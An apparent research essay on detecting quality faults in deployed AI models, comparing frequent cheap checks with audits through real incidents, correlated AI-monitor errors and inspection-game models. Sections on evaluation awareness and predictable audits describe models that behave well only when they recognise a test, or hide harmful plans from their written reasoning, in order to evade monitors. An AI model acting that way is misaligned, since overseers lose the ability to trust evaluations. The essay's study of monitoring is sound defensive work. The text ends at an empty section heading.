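A bug that affects so few requests is hard to find by testing average quality. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of test questions right, but only 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of questions go to those servers, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points, and a test would need about 250,000 questions for that drop to be twice the typical random error. If 16% of questions go there, about 625 would be enough. Testers who also recorded which server answered each question could find the fault even at the early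 rate of 0.8% with about 2,000 questions, because around 16 of those would go to the wrong servers and their low scores would stand out.

The second bug began on August 25 and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. On September 2, Anthropic identified the bug and reversed the change that caused it. A script that checked live answers for unexpected characters might have found it within hours, and Anthropic has since added tests of this kind to its release process.

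The third bug sometimes made the system discard the most likely next token. It came from a flaw in the software that translates Anthropic's code for its chips. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the flaw until Anthropic removed it on August 26, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4, but for Claude Opus 3 only on September 12, after noticing further user reports. Frequent checks would have helped because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. They would have had to run on the live servers, since the bug appeared only under certain loads and configurations.

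Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status updates, confirmed two bugs affecting Claude on September 9, five weeks after the first began. Anthropic's regular evaluations had missed both of these bugs and a third, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also made the bugs harder to reproduce by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

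### Claude Code in spring 2026

The Claude Code bug in idle sessions was one of three changes that lowered quality in March and April 2026. In the earliest, on March 4, Anthropic deliberately reduced the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7, after 34 days. Because Anthropic already knew that quality had fallen slightly, acting sooner on the complaints would have shortened the delay more than another test.

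The bug in idle sessions lasted 15 days. Two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. The most useful check would probably have been a test that resumed an idle session in the public version, without those experiments. The bug also made the system reprocess text it would normally have cached, and Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. An alert on the number of cache misses might therefore have revealed the fault early, without any judgement of answer quality.

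On April 16, Anthropic added the instruction to keep answers short. It removed the instruction four days later, after a broader set of evaluations showed the 3% drop. Anthropic ran those evaluations only because it was already investigating complaints. Running them before release could have prevented the fault.

Users had also collected evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had begun to edit code before researching it and was reasoning less deeply. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified, although its account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims. Some users felt "gaslit" by the company's initial response, which had implied that nothing was wrong.

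### Grok's system prompt

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed its system prompt without authorisation, according to an xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours. Anyone on X could see the replies, so people noticed quickly.

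xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this change bypassed it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. An automatic comparison between the live prompt and the last approved version could have raised an alarm within minutes, at almost no cost.

Comparing the live prompt with the approved one would have been less useful two months later, when a software update led Grok to praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". The problem peaked on July 8, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt that led Grok to copy the tone of extremist posts, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If the instruction was part of an approved update, the two prompts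 would have matched. Testing the new prompt on a sample of extremist posts would have been a better safeguard.

### Faults that lasted for months

Even a serious search can miss some faults. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team assigned a group of engineers to investigate possible causes full-time for a week. They found several small faults but no single large one. For example, some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At a rate of 0.25%, a random sample of 1,000 sessions would have about an 8% chance of containing no example of this bug.

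The team published its findings on October 31 but had missed a slowdown present since October 1. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer Fitch, traces the slowdown to a security measure that ran whenever Codex started and changed the settings passed to programs Codex launched. Those programs then switched to a slower way of working without a clear error message. Fitch explains that the problem occurred only in the released version and on some users' computers. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, after the fault had gone undiagnosed for 99 days. The report included instructions for reproducing the problem, and a fix followed the next day.

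Another fault lasted even longer because OpenAI noticed it early but thought it seemed harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models mentioned goblins more and more often. In November 2025, after users complained about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar tone, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The company did not look for the cause until the habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4.

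The cause was a training reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which favoured metaphors about such creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit.

Waiting was reasonable if the goblins were the only concern, because a few odd metaphors do little harm. But the underlying fault was that a reward meant for one setting changed the model's behaviour in others. A similar fault could be serious if the reward encouraged something worse.

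### The delays compared

Repair time in the table runs from when the developer accepted that there was a fault to when it fixed it for most users. Where the developer has not published enough dates to separate the first two periods, one figure covers both. The last column is a judgement made with hindsight.

| Fault | Before any signal | Before the developer believed it | Repair | Total | What would have helped most |
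|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o sycophancy** | None, as testers had doubts before release | 3 days | 2 days | 5 days | A test for sycophancy |
| **Claude requests sent to the wrong servers** | A few days at most | About 3 weeks | About a week | 30 days | Tests that record which servers answered |
| **Stray characters in Claude's answers** | 8 days for both | Included | Same day | 8 days | A check for unexpected characters |
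| **Claude's discarded tokens** | 9 days for both (Haiku 3.5) | Included | Same day | 9 days (17 for Opus 3) | Frequent tests on live servers |
| **Claude Code, lower reasoning effort** | None, as tests showed a small loss before release | About a month | Same day | 34 days | Faster action on complaints |
| **Claude Code, idle sessions** | About a week at most for both | Included | Over a week | 15 days | A test of idle sessions in the public version |
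| **Claude Code, short answers** | Up to 4 days | None | Same day | 4 days | Broader tests before release |
| **Grok, May 2025** | Hours at most for both | Included | Hours at most | A few hours | An alert on prompt changes |
| **Codex slowdown** | 99 days for both | Included | 1 day | 100 days | Better diagnosis of complaints |
| **Goblins** | Less than a month | About 4 months | Incomplete when GPT-5.5 launched | Over 5 months | Earlier investigation of a known signal |

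Running the developer's existing checks more often would have made little difference in most of these cases, because those checks did not cover the faults. Six of the ten faults required a check better suited to the problem, and three required better handling of a signal that the developer already had or could have had. Only the discarded tokens clearly required frequent checks.

Most of the missing checks would still have been cheap. Quarterly audits would have been too slow for nearly all of these faults. A quarterly audit that took 14 days to report its results would have had about an 18% chance of starting early enough to report the 30-day server fault before Anthropic fixed it. Faults that lasted less than two weeks would have ended before such an audit could report them.

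Developers find faults much sooner when requests fail outright, because failed requests are easy to count automatically, whereas somebody has to judge whether an answer has become slightly worse. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that errors began at 00:50 UTC on September 22 and that the company announced an investigation seven minutes later. It had identified the cause by 01:17, and the errors ended at 02:10. In *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Anthropic announced a fix six minutes after its first public notice.

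### Users as a detection channel

User complaints helped uncover most of the faults in the table. Users constantly try combinations of features that no test suite covers. Complaints are less useful for identifying what is wrong, because some people are always dissatisfied and the same symptom can have several causes. For example, the Codex team concluded that part of the apparent decline came from changes in how people used the tool. More sessions had become so long that the model had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, which made it less accurate.

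Better information about each complaint can speed up diagnosis. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI changed its feedback command so engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that processed it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

Detailed evidence doesn't guarantee a fast response. In summer 2026, paying ChatGPT users found that requests for GPT-5.6 were returning technical data that named a weaker model, GPT-5.5-mini. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, one user described first reporting the problem on July 10 and twice sending screen recordings to support without getting a solution. Another user, in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, saw normal service return on August 26, and OpenAI staff mentioned a fix that had helped some people. Those dates are 47 days apart, but the two users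 may not have had the same fault. OpenAI staff later explained in the first thread that the company sometimes limits access to models because of account activity, so some of the downgrades may have been deliberate.

Users also miss faults that they like or cannot see. People in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic model. A programmer quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious to a person working with the model, but in an automated process it may not show until several tasks later.

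### What the companies changed

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also planned to let some volunteers try updates early and to announce even minor ones. The Decoder reported that xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's system prompts, review changes more strictly and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The "MechaHitler" episode came less than two months later.

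In September 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its live servers and better tools for investigating feedback without compromising privacy. Less than six months later, it was again relying on users to find faults. The new server tests might have missed these faults because they were in Claude Code and did not affect the API. Anthropic then said it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

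Anthropic and OpenAI also found that their employees had been using different setups from their customers. OpenAI moved all its staff to the public setup of Codex during the 2025 investigation. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code.

Anthropic also plans to release risky changes gradually. If a change reaches only 5% of users at first, a fault does about a twentieth as much harm per day. But complaints also arrive more slowly, so the company may take longer to notice the fault, and by then about as many people may have had a bad experience as in a full release. Gradual release mainly reduces the harm done afterwards, while the company decides whether to believe the complaints and looks for the cause. Those stages took about four weeks for the server fault of August 2025.

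### Faults missing from the record

These cases include only faults that somebody discovered and that the developer or a user described publicly, so they are not a representative sample. Long-lasting faults are especially likely to be missing. Suppose half of all faults are found after a week and half after a year. Six months after a group of faults began, every published account would describe one found after a week. Very short faults are probably missing too, since a company has little reason to write about a problem it fixed before anyone complained.

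The record also makes user reports look more important than they are, because companies tend to publish an explanation when many customers are angry. They are less likely to disclose faults that an internal monitor caught, and they say little about most other changes, even when researchers ask.

All the faults in the table produced behaviour that somebody could see in ordinary use. None was a dormant dangerous capability or a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger, either of which could have been present the whole time without causing any complaints.

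## When does the case for frequent cheap checks fail?

Larremore and colleagues could rank testing frequency above sensitivity because of how infections behave. The virus multiplies, so a weak test that misses it today will probably find it in a day or two. Much of the harm comes later, when the person infects others, and the virus does not behave differently on testing days. Faults in AI models may differ in each of these respects. Most of the differences weaken the case for frequent cheap checks, but a few strengthen it.

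### Faults that stay below the threshold

Suppose two checks measure the share of bad answers a model gives. The strong check can detect a rise of 1 percentage point, and the weak check a rise of 5. A fault that grows like an infection might start at 0.1 points and double every day, so that its size after *t* days is

*x*(*t*) = 0.1 × 2ᵗ.

Another fault might grow quickly at first and then level off at 3 points:

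*x*(*t*) = 3(1 − e^(−*t*/3)).

| Day | Fault that keeps doubling | Fault that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |
| **4** | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |
| **6** | 6.4 points | 2.6 points |
| **8** | 25.6 points | 2.8 points |

The strong check can detect the doubling fault after 3.3 days and the weak check after 5.6, a difference of only 2.3 days. The fault that levels off passes the strong check's threshold after 1.2 days but never reaches the weak check's, so the weak check can't detect it even if the operator runs it every minute. Many faults in deployed models also level off, because a single software change causes them and they reach full size almost at once. A few keep growing, such as a new jailbreak that does more harm as users share it.

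If random variation sets the weak check's threshold, the operator can lower it by combining results. Averaging *n* independent checks divides the threshold by √*n*, so three checks could detect a rise of 3 points. Matching the strong check's threshold would take 25 checks, or about four and a half days at one check every 4.4 hours. CUSUM combines results in a similar way.

Combining results helps less if the check measures the wrong thing. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to monitor a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Average accuracy is easy to interpret but can hide a fault that affects one group of patients, just as a test of average quality could hide the misrouted Claude requests. Checking each group separately would reveal the fault but requires enough data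 on every group and a correction for the extra comparisons.

Some harms are too thinly spread to show up in any single conversation, so reading more conversations one at a time would not reveal them. Rao and colleagues cite a concern that incident reports may miss harm that affects thousands of people but is not observable in any one of them. To detect such harm, researchers would need to compare large groups of users over a long period, which is closer to an audit.

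### Repeating the same miss

The delay formula gives every check a fresh chance to find the fault. If a share *b* of faults lies in the check's blind spot, and each check catches any other fault with probability *s*, the chance that *n* checks find a fault is

(1 − *b*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ).

This can never exceed 1 − *b*. In each row of the table, a single check finds 20% of faults.

| | 1 check | 10 checks | 100 checks |
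|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent checks** | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| **Checks blind to 30% of faults** | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| **Perfectly correlated checks** | 20% | 20% | 20% |

As with the text monitors' miss rates, testing the check once on each fault would not tell these cases apart.

In the worked example, even a small blind spot can cost more than the checks. Suppose a fault that the cheap check cannot detect lasts 100 days, about as long as the Codex slowdown, before somebody finds it by other means. With four faults a year at $20,000 a day, each percentage point of faults in the blind spot adds $80,000 a year. Cheap checks alone would still cost less than audits alone until the blind spot covered about a third of faults, assuming the audits had none. If undetected faults lasted a year, that limit would fall to about 9%.

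Repeating a check also cannot correct a biased measurement. In the hospital example from Feng and colleagues, doctors may arrange extra follow-up for patients the model rates high-risk. If the follow-up works, fewer of those patients return to hospital, and the model's correct warnings look like false alarms. Data on more patients would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The hospital could correct for this by randomly assigning follow-up to some patients, or by adjusting statistically for who received it. COVID-19 testing has no close equivalent to this problem, because taking a swab does not change the amount of virus in the sample.

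### Monitors that make the same mistakes

An operator could try to shrink the blind spot by using several AI monitors, but this works only if they miss different things. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Each model got roughly 28% to 36% of 1,000 questions wrong. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

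A standard formula converts the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent monitors:

effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The nine models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote. Some of the shared errors may have been reasonable interpretations, because the test deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed.

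Newer and more accurate models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

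Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how much a second monitor helps. If two monitors miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of faults, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

If two monitors each miss 8% and their errors are independent, they would both miss 0.64%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they would both miss 4.8%, and the second monitor would catch 40% of what the first one missed instead of 92%.

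Choosing monitors from different developers may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer. But Gorbett and colleagues used activation probes to test pairs of open models on true and false claims, and found a smaller benefit in practice. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Pairs of probes jointly accepted fewer false claims than pairs of written answers did, but only because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were just as correlated.

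Hossain and colleagues found that adding small open models to a panel of leading ones made the judges' errors more independent, but this did not fully make up for the small models' lower accuracy. The correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different developers.

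Operators can find some errors that models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses the error when both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are then consistent.

These experiments gave different models the same question, whereas a deployed monitor usually sees the same fault in many different conversations, which may give it some more chances to catch it. The results still suggest that an operator should measure how often two monitors fail on the same cases before treating the second as an independent check.

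### When early detection saves little

The benefit of finding a fault early depends on how quickly the fault causes harm. The table assumes that the harm is spread evenly over a fixed period after the fault begins. It shows how much of that harm an operator would prevent by finding the fault after 0.8 days, the mean delay for cheap checks on the $200,000 budget, or after 64 days, the mean delay for audits on the same budget.

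| Period over which the harm occurs | Prevented after 0.8 days | Prevented after 64 days |
|---|---|---|
| **One hour** | 0% | 0% |
| **30 days** | 97% | 0% |
| **One year** | 99.8% | 82% |

Frequent checks have the largest advantage when harm builds up over days or weeks. Both kinds of check are too late for harm done within an hour. If harm builds up over a year, an audit also prevents most of it.

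Even when harm is immediate and irreversible for each victim, it can build up steadily across a service. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may injure one person within minutes, but it goes on to advise others. Finding the fault after a day is too late to help the first victim, but it can protect people who would have asked the next week.

A check can prevent the first injury only if it runs before the output takes effect. The operator then gets only one chance to catch each harmful action, so sensitivity matters much more than frequency. A check with a sensitivity of 0.2 would miss 80% of harmful actions. Even the Iris Cyber Probe flagged about a third of harmful conversations late or not at all. False alarms also interrupt work directly. A 1% false-alarm rate would stop an agent about ten times in every 1,000 harmless actions.

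Releasing a model's weights is also hard to undo. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If a developer discovers a dangerous capability the day after release, other people already have copies. Finding it then may help people prepare defences, but a thorough audit before release could have prevented the problem.

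### One model, many users

COVID-19 screening has to test each person separately, while all users of a hosted AI service may share one model. This makes frequent checks better value for a large service. When a city tests everyone, both the cost of testing and the harm from missed infections grow with the population, so the best interval is the same for a large city as for a small one. A test that sends fixed prompts to a model costs the same for a thousand users as for a billion, while the harm from a fault grows with the number of users. With *N* users and a harm rate of *h* per user, the best interval is

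*T*\* = √(*c*/(λ*Nhk*)).

With four times as many users, the operator should check twice as often, and the cost per user of checking and waiting halves. Monitors that read every conversation lack this advantage because their cost grows with traffic.

The operator can also find a shared fault in many places. As with the workplace outbreaks in the Australian model, one positive result is enough to reveal the problem, so the operator does not need to check every user. Checking only some users works less well for faults that affect only some servers or features.

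False alarms do more harm when one model serves everyone, because an automatic shutdown cuts off every user, whereas a false positive COVID-19 test sends home one healthy person. If each shutdown cost $50,000, a 2% false-alarm rate would raise the total yearly cost of cheap checks at their best interval from $229,000 to $760,000. Audits would be cheaper only if each shutdown cost more than about $800,000.

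Most alarms do not require a shutdown, though. An operator can investigate first, return to the previous version of the model, or send a small share of traffic to another version and compare the results. These options are less disruptive than stopping the service, and some can fix the fault for all users at once, whereas isolating one infected person leaves all the other infections in place.

### Models that recognise a test

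A model may behave differently if it can tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three developers' families of closed models, so current models may do better still. Needham and colleagues (2025), using different records, found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for tasks carried out by agents.

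These results show that the models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for all six models it examined, simple probes of the model's activations could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, with AUCs above 0.7.

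By a rough calculation, a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could reduce an audit's sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.44. This assumes that the model's scores for tests and real conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.89. It could then recognise about 54% of tests while mistaking only 5% of real conversations for tests. The mean delay with quarterly audits would rise from 64 days to about 175, provided that each audit had an independent chance of going unrecognised. If the model recognised the same audit every time, repeating it would not help.

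Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for audits that use artificial scenarios than for monitors that read live traffic. If a monitor scores every real conversation, there are no unmonitored ones for the model to single out. If it reads a random 1%, the model cannot tell which ones. Some cheap checks lack this advantage. For example, a script that sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to recognise, although this matters little if the script is meant to detect an accidental change in the weights.

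Live monitoring could fail if a model learns what the monitor misses. Rao and colleagues cite a concern that models may appear cooperative but pursue other goals when detection is unlikely. For example, a model might leave a harmful plan out of its written reasoning.

Auditors can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that a model's awareness of being tested matters less when the test uses the same tasks as deployment. A task that makes the model suspect a test will probably do so in deployment too, so the test remains representative. Such tests are harder to arrange for dangerous tasks that nobody yet gives to models.

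Developers can also compare how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real traffic. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates for Beam, except in tests that used jailbreaks, but warns that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. Auditors with access to activations can also change the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which doing this changed the models' safety-related behaviour.

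### Providers that know the schedule

A provider can also behave differently when it expects a check. Suppose a company saves $10,000 a day by secretly giving customers a cheaper model than the one they pay for. If a check catches it that day, it pays a $1 million penalty. If checks happen with probability *p* on any given day, cheating pays only when

$10,000 > *p* × *s* × $1,000,000.

With a sensitivity of 0.2, a 5% chance of a check each day, or one check every 20 days on average, is enough to remove the gain from cheating. Audits with a sensitivity of 0.95 could be 95 days apart. At the prices in the worked example, the cheap checks would cost $5 a day and the audits about $530 a day. Cheap checks are therefore a much less expensive deterrent, but only if the company cannot predict them and cannot cheat in a way they never detect. If it knows the dates, *p* is zero on all the days without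 a check, and it can cheat safely on those days.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) found that the best timing depends on the inspector's aim. Inspections meant to encourage good behaviour should be equally likely at every moment. Inspections meant to gather information about quality that changes over time should come at regular intervals, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little. When both aims matter, the best policy is to wait a fixed time after each inspection, then inspect some firms at once and the rest at random times.

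Predictable audits can still deter cheating if they examine past behavior. A company would gain little from behaving well only on the day of an audit if the auditors could read its records for the whole year. The auditors would need some assurance that the records were complete.

In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports a performance measure 12 times. One strategy was to report honestly when an audit was due and inflate the figure by five percentage points at other times. Audits on known dates never caught this. Auditing more often after a suspicious result also failed, because the scheduled audits found nothing suspicious. The strategy stopped working when the auditor chose the dates at random and kept them secret.

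Even auditing every report would not catch a company that could choose how much evidence to provide. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, the auditor allowed for random error in the reported figure. If the true share is around 40%, the allowance is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases but nearly 10 with 100, so a company using the smaller sample could inflate the figure by 5 points without triggering an alarm. Burnat and Davidson suggest requiring a minimum sample size. Their simulation shows how such strategies could work, but not how often real companies use them.

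A field experiment in Chile found that frequent inspections can be less effective than infrequent ones. The government bans sales of hake, an overfished species, every September. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, randomly varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited street markets, and sent undercover shoppers to check whether hake was still on sale. Many vendors hid the fish, or kept it on ice and claimed to have bought it in August. Unpredictable visits reduced sales much more than visits on a regular schedule. More frequent visits reduced sales less, because vendors learned the inspectors' routines sooner. A later version of the study, *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), found that these tricks spread over time in a way that fitted this explanation.

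An AI provider could learn to recognise a customer's checks if the customer sent the same prompts from the same account every hour. It could then answer those prompts with the original model while giving other users a cheaper one. Customers can make this harder by varying the prompts, accounts and times. An operator checking its own model for accidental bugs does not face this problem, because such bugs do not change in response to the checks.

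### What random timing costs

Random timing makes detection slower on average. The simplest random schedule gives each moment the same chance of a check, whatever happened before. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) calls this "memoryless" and describes how to schedule a small team of inspectors so that the gaps between visits follow the required pattern.

If the mean interval is *T*, a fault waits *T* days on average for the next check, not *T*/2, because it is more likely to begin during a long gap than a short one. Each miss then adds another *T* days, so

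expected delay = *T* + *T*(1/*s* − 1) + *L* = *T*/*s* + *L*.

Random timing makes the mean delay half an interval longer than regular checks do. On the $200,000 budget, it adds about two hours to the cheap check's mean delay of 0.8 days, and 46 days to the audit's, which rises from 64 days to 110. Even at the best intervals, random timing would cost about $12,000 a year for cheap checks and $680,000 for audits.

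An auditor can reduce the extra delay by choosing one random date in each quarter. A fault would then wait about eight days longer for an audit, on average, than with regular quarterly audits, instead of 46 days longer. But a company audited in the first week of a quarter would know that it would not be audited again until the next quarter.

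## How should cheap checks and audits be combined?

When an operator runs both cheap checks and audits, the cheap checks will usually find any fault they can detect long before an audit does. Audits are then needed mainly for faults the cheap checks cannot detect, so the size of this blind spot determines how often to audit. The calculation below is original and uses the invented prices from the earlier example.

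### Dividing the work

Suppose a share *b* of faults lies in the cheap checks' blind spot, and each check has a 0.2 probability of catching any other fault. The calculation ignores the few of those other faults that an audit would find first. Audits then cover faults that begin at a rate of *b*λ instead of λ, and their best interval becomes

*T*\* = √(*c*/(*b*λ*hk*)).

This is 1/√*b* times the best interval for audits alone. If *b* is 0.1, audits can be 3.2 times as far apart, or 64 days instead of 20.

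The cost follows from the earlier formulas. With four faults a year at $20,000 a day, λ*h* is about $219, which is the average harm per day for each day that faults go undetected. If *b* is 0.1, $197 of this comes from faults that the cheap checks can detect and $22 from the blind spot. A cheap check costs $200, including the investigation of false alarms at a rate of 2%, so the best interval between cheap checks is

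√(200/(197 × 4.5)) = 0.47 days,

or about 11 hours. Running these checks and waiting for them to succeed costs 2√(200 × 197 × 4.5), or about $840 a day. For audits, the same cost is 2√(50,000 × 22 × 0.55), or about $1,560 a day. The audits' 14-day turnaround adds 22 × 14, or about $310 a day. The total is about $2,700 a day, compared with $8,000 for audits alone.

| Blind spot | Time between cheap checks | Time between audits | Total cost per day | Share of spending that goes to audits |
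|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 11 hours | 203 days | $1,400 | 36% |
| **10%** | 11 hours | 64 days | $2,700 | 65% |
| **30%** | 13 hours | 37 days | $4,400 | 78% |
| **50%** | 15 hours | 29 days | $5,600 | 85% |
| **100% (audits alone)** | None | 20 days | $8,000 | 100% |

Audits should get a large share of the budget even when there are few faults that cheap checks cannot detect. If cheap checks cannot detect 10% of faults, about two-thirds of the money should go to audits, because finding those faults is so expensive. Cheap checks are still worth adding unless they cannot detect more than about 97% of faults.

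The best split between cheap checks and audits is the same whatever the budget. With a 10% blind spot, an operator with $200,000 a year should spend about $130,000 of that on audits, one every 141 days, and $70,000 on cheap checks, roughly one a day. The total cost, including harm, would be about $1.3 million a year, compared with $5.35 million if the whole budget went to audits.

Audits are not always worth adding to cheap checks. If cheap checks miss 10% of faults, auditing at the best interval costs as much as leaving each missed fault in place for 85 days. The operator should therefore skip audits if users would notice the missed faults within a month, but audits are worthwhile if the faults are dormant capabilities that no user would notice. Auditing annually, as Illinois will require, would be best in this example only if cheap checks missed about 0.3% of faults.

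### Letting the evidence trigger an audit

Auditing on a fixed schedule makes no use of what the cheap checks find between audits. *A Quickest Detection Problem with False Negatives* (De Angelis, Garg and Zhou, 2022) works out when to inspect if a free but noisy signal is always available. In the model, a fault begins at an unknown time and makes the signal drift. Inspections never give false positives, but they miss a real fault with probability ε. The operator wants to minimise the number of inspections plus a penalty that grows with the detection delay.

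The operator continually updates π, the probability that a fault has begun. The best rule is to inspect whenever π reaches a fixed threshold. If the inspection finds nothing, π falls to

επ/(1 − (1 − ε)π).

The numerator is the chance that there is a fault and the inspection missed it, and the denominator is the total chance of a negative result. In an example from the paper, inspections miss 40% of faults and the best threshold is 0.792. A negative result lowers the probability of a fault only to 0.603, and the operator goes back to watching the signal. In one simulated run, the fault began unusually late, and the operator made five inspections before it began, missed it on the sixth and found it on the seventh. The rule requires about two inspections on average.

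In the running example, the cheap checks can serve as the signal. An alarm is ten times as likely with a detectable fault as without one (0.2 against 0.02), so it multiplies the odds of a fault by ten. A clean result multiplies them by 0.82. CUSUM adds the logarithms of these multipliers. If the probability of a fault starts at 1%, two alarms in a row raise it to about 50%. If the operator then orders an audit that misses 5% of faults, a clean result lowers the probability to just under 5%. A clean result from another cheap check would lower it only to 45%.

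De Angelis and colleagues show that a higher miss rate raises the threshold for inspecting, so the operator should wait for stronger evidence. But a negative result from a less reliable inspection changes the probability of a problem very little, so in their numerical examples the next inspection follows sooner. As the miss rate approaches 100%, the threshold does too, and the operator would hardly ever inspect, however suspicious the signal. De Angelis and colleagues suggest extending their model so that the operator can act without confirmation, with a penalty if the suspicion is wrong. An AI company could do this by returning to the previous version of an AI model before it knows what went wrong.

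In the mathematical model, inspections give immediate results, the operator knows how the signal will behave after a fault, and repeated inspections miss the same fault independently. In practice, an audit may take weeks. If auditors found nothing because nobody thought to look in the right place, the formula would also lower the probability of a fault too much.

Escalation can also discard real alarms. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated security monitoring at a large technology company, with a language model deciding which alerts human analysts should see. The model removed 90% of false positives, but also 31% to 44% of the real attacks it was shown. In the running example, suppose a filter removed 90% of false alarms and 40% of real ones. If it made a fresh decision each time, the benefit of fewer false alarms would roughly offset the loss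 of real ones. If it always dismissed the same faults, it would enlarge the blind spot from 10% to 46%. Canale got better results by sending the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, so that the model could not dismiss them.

### A cheap judge, a strong judge and human ratings

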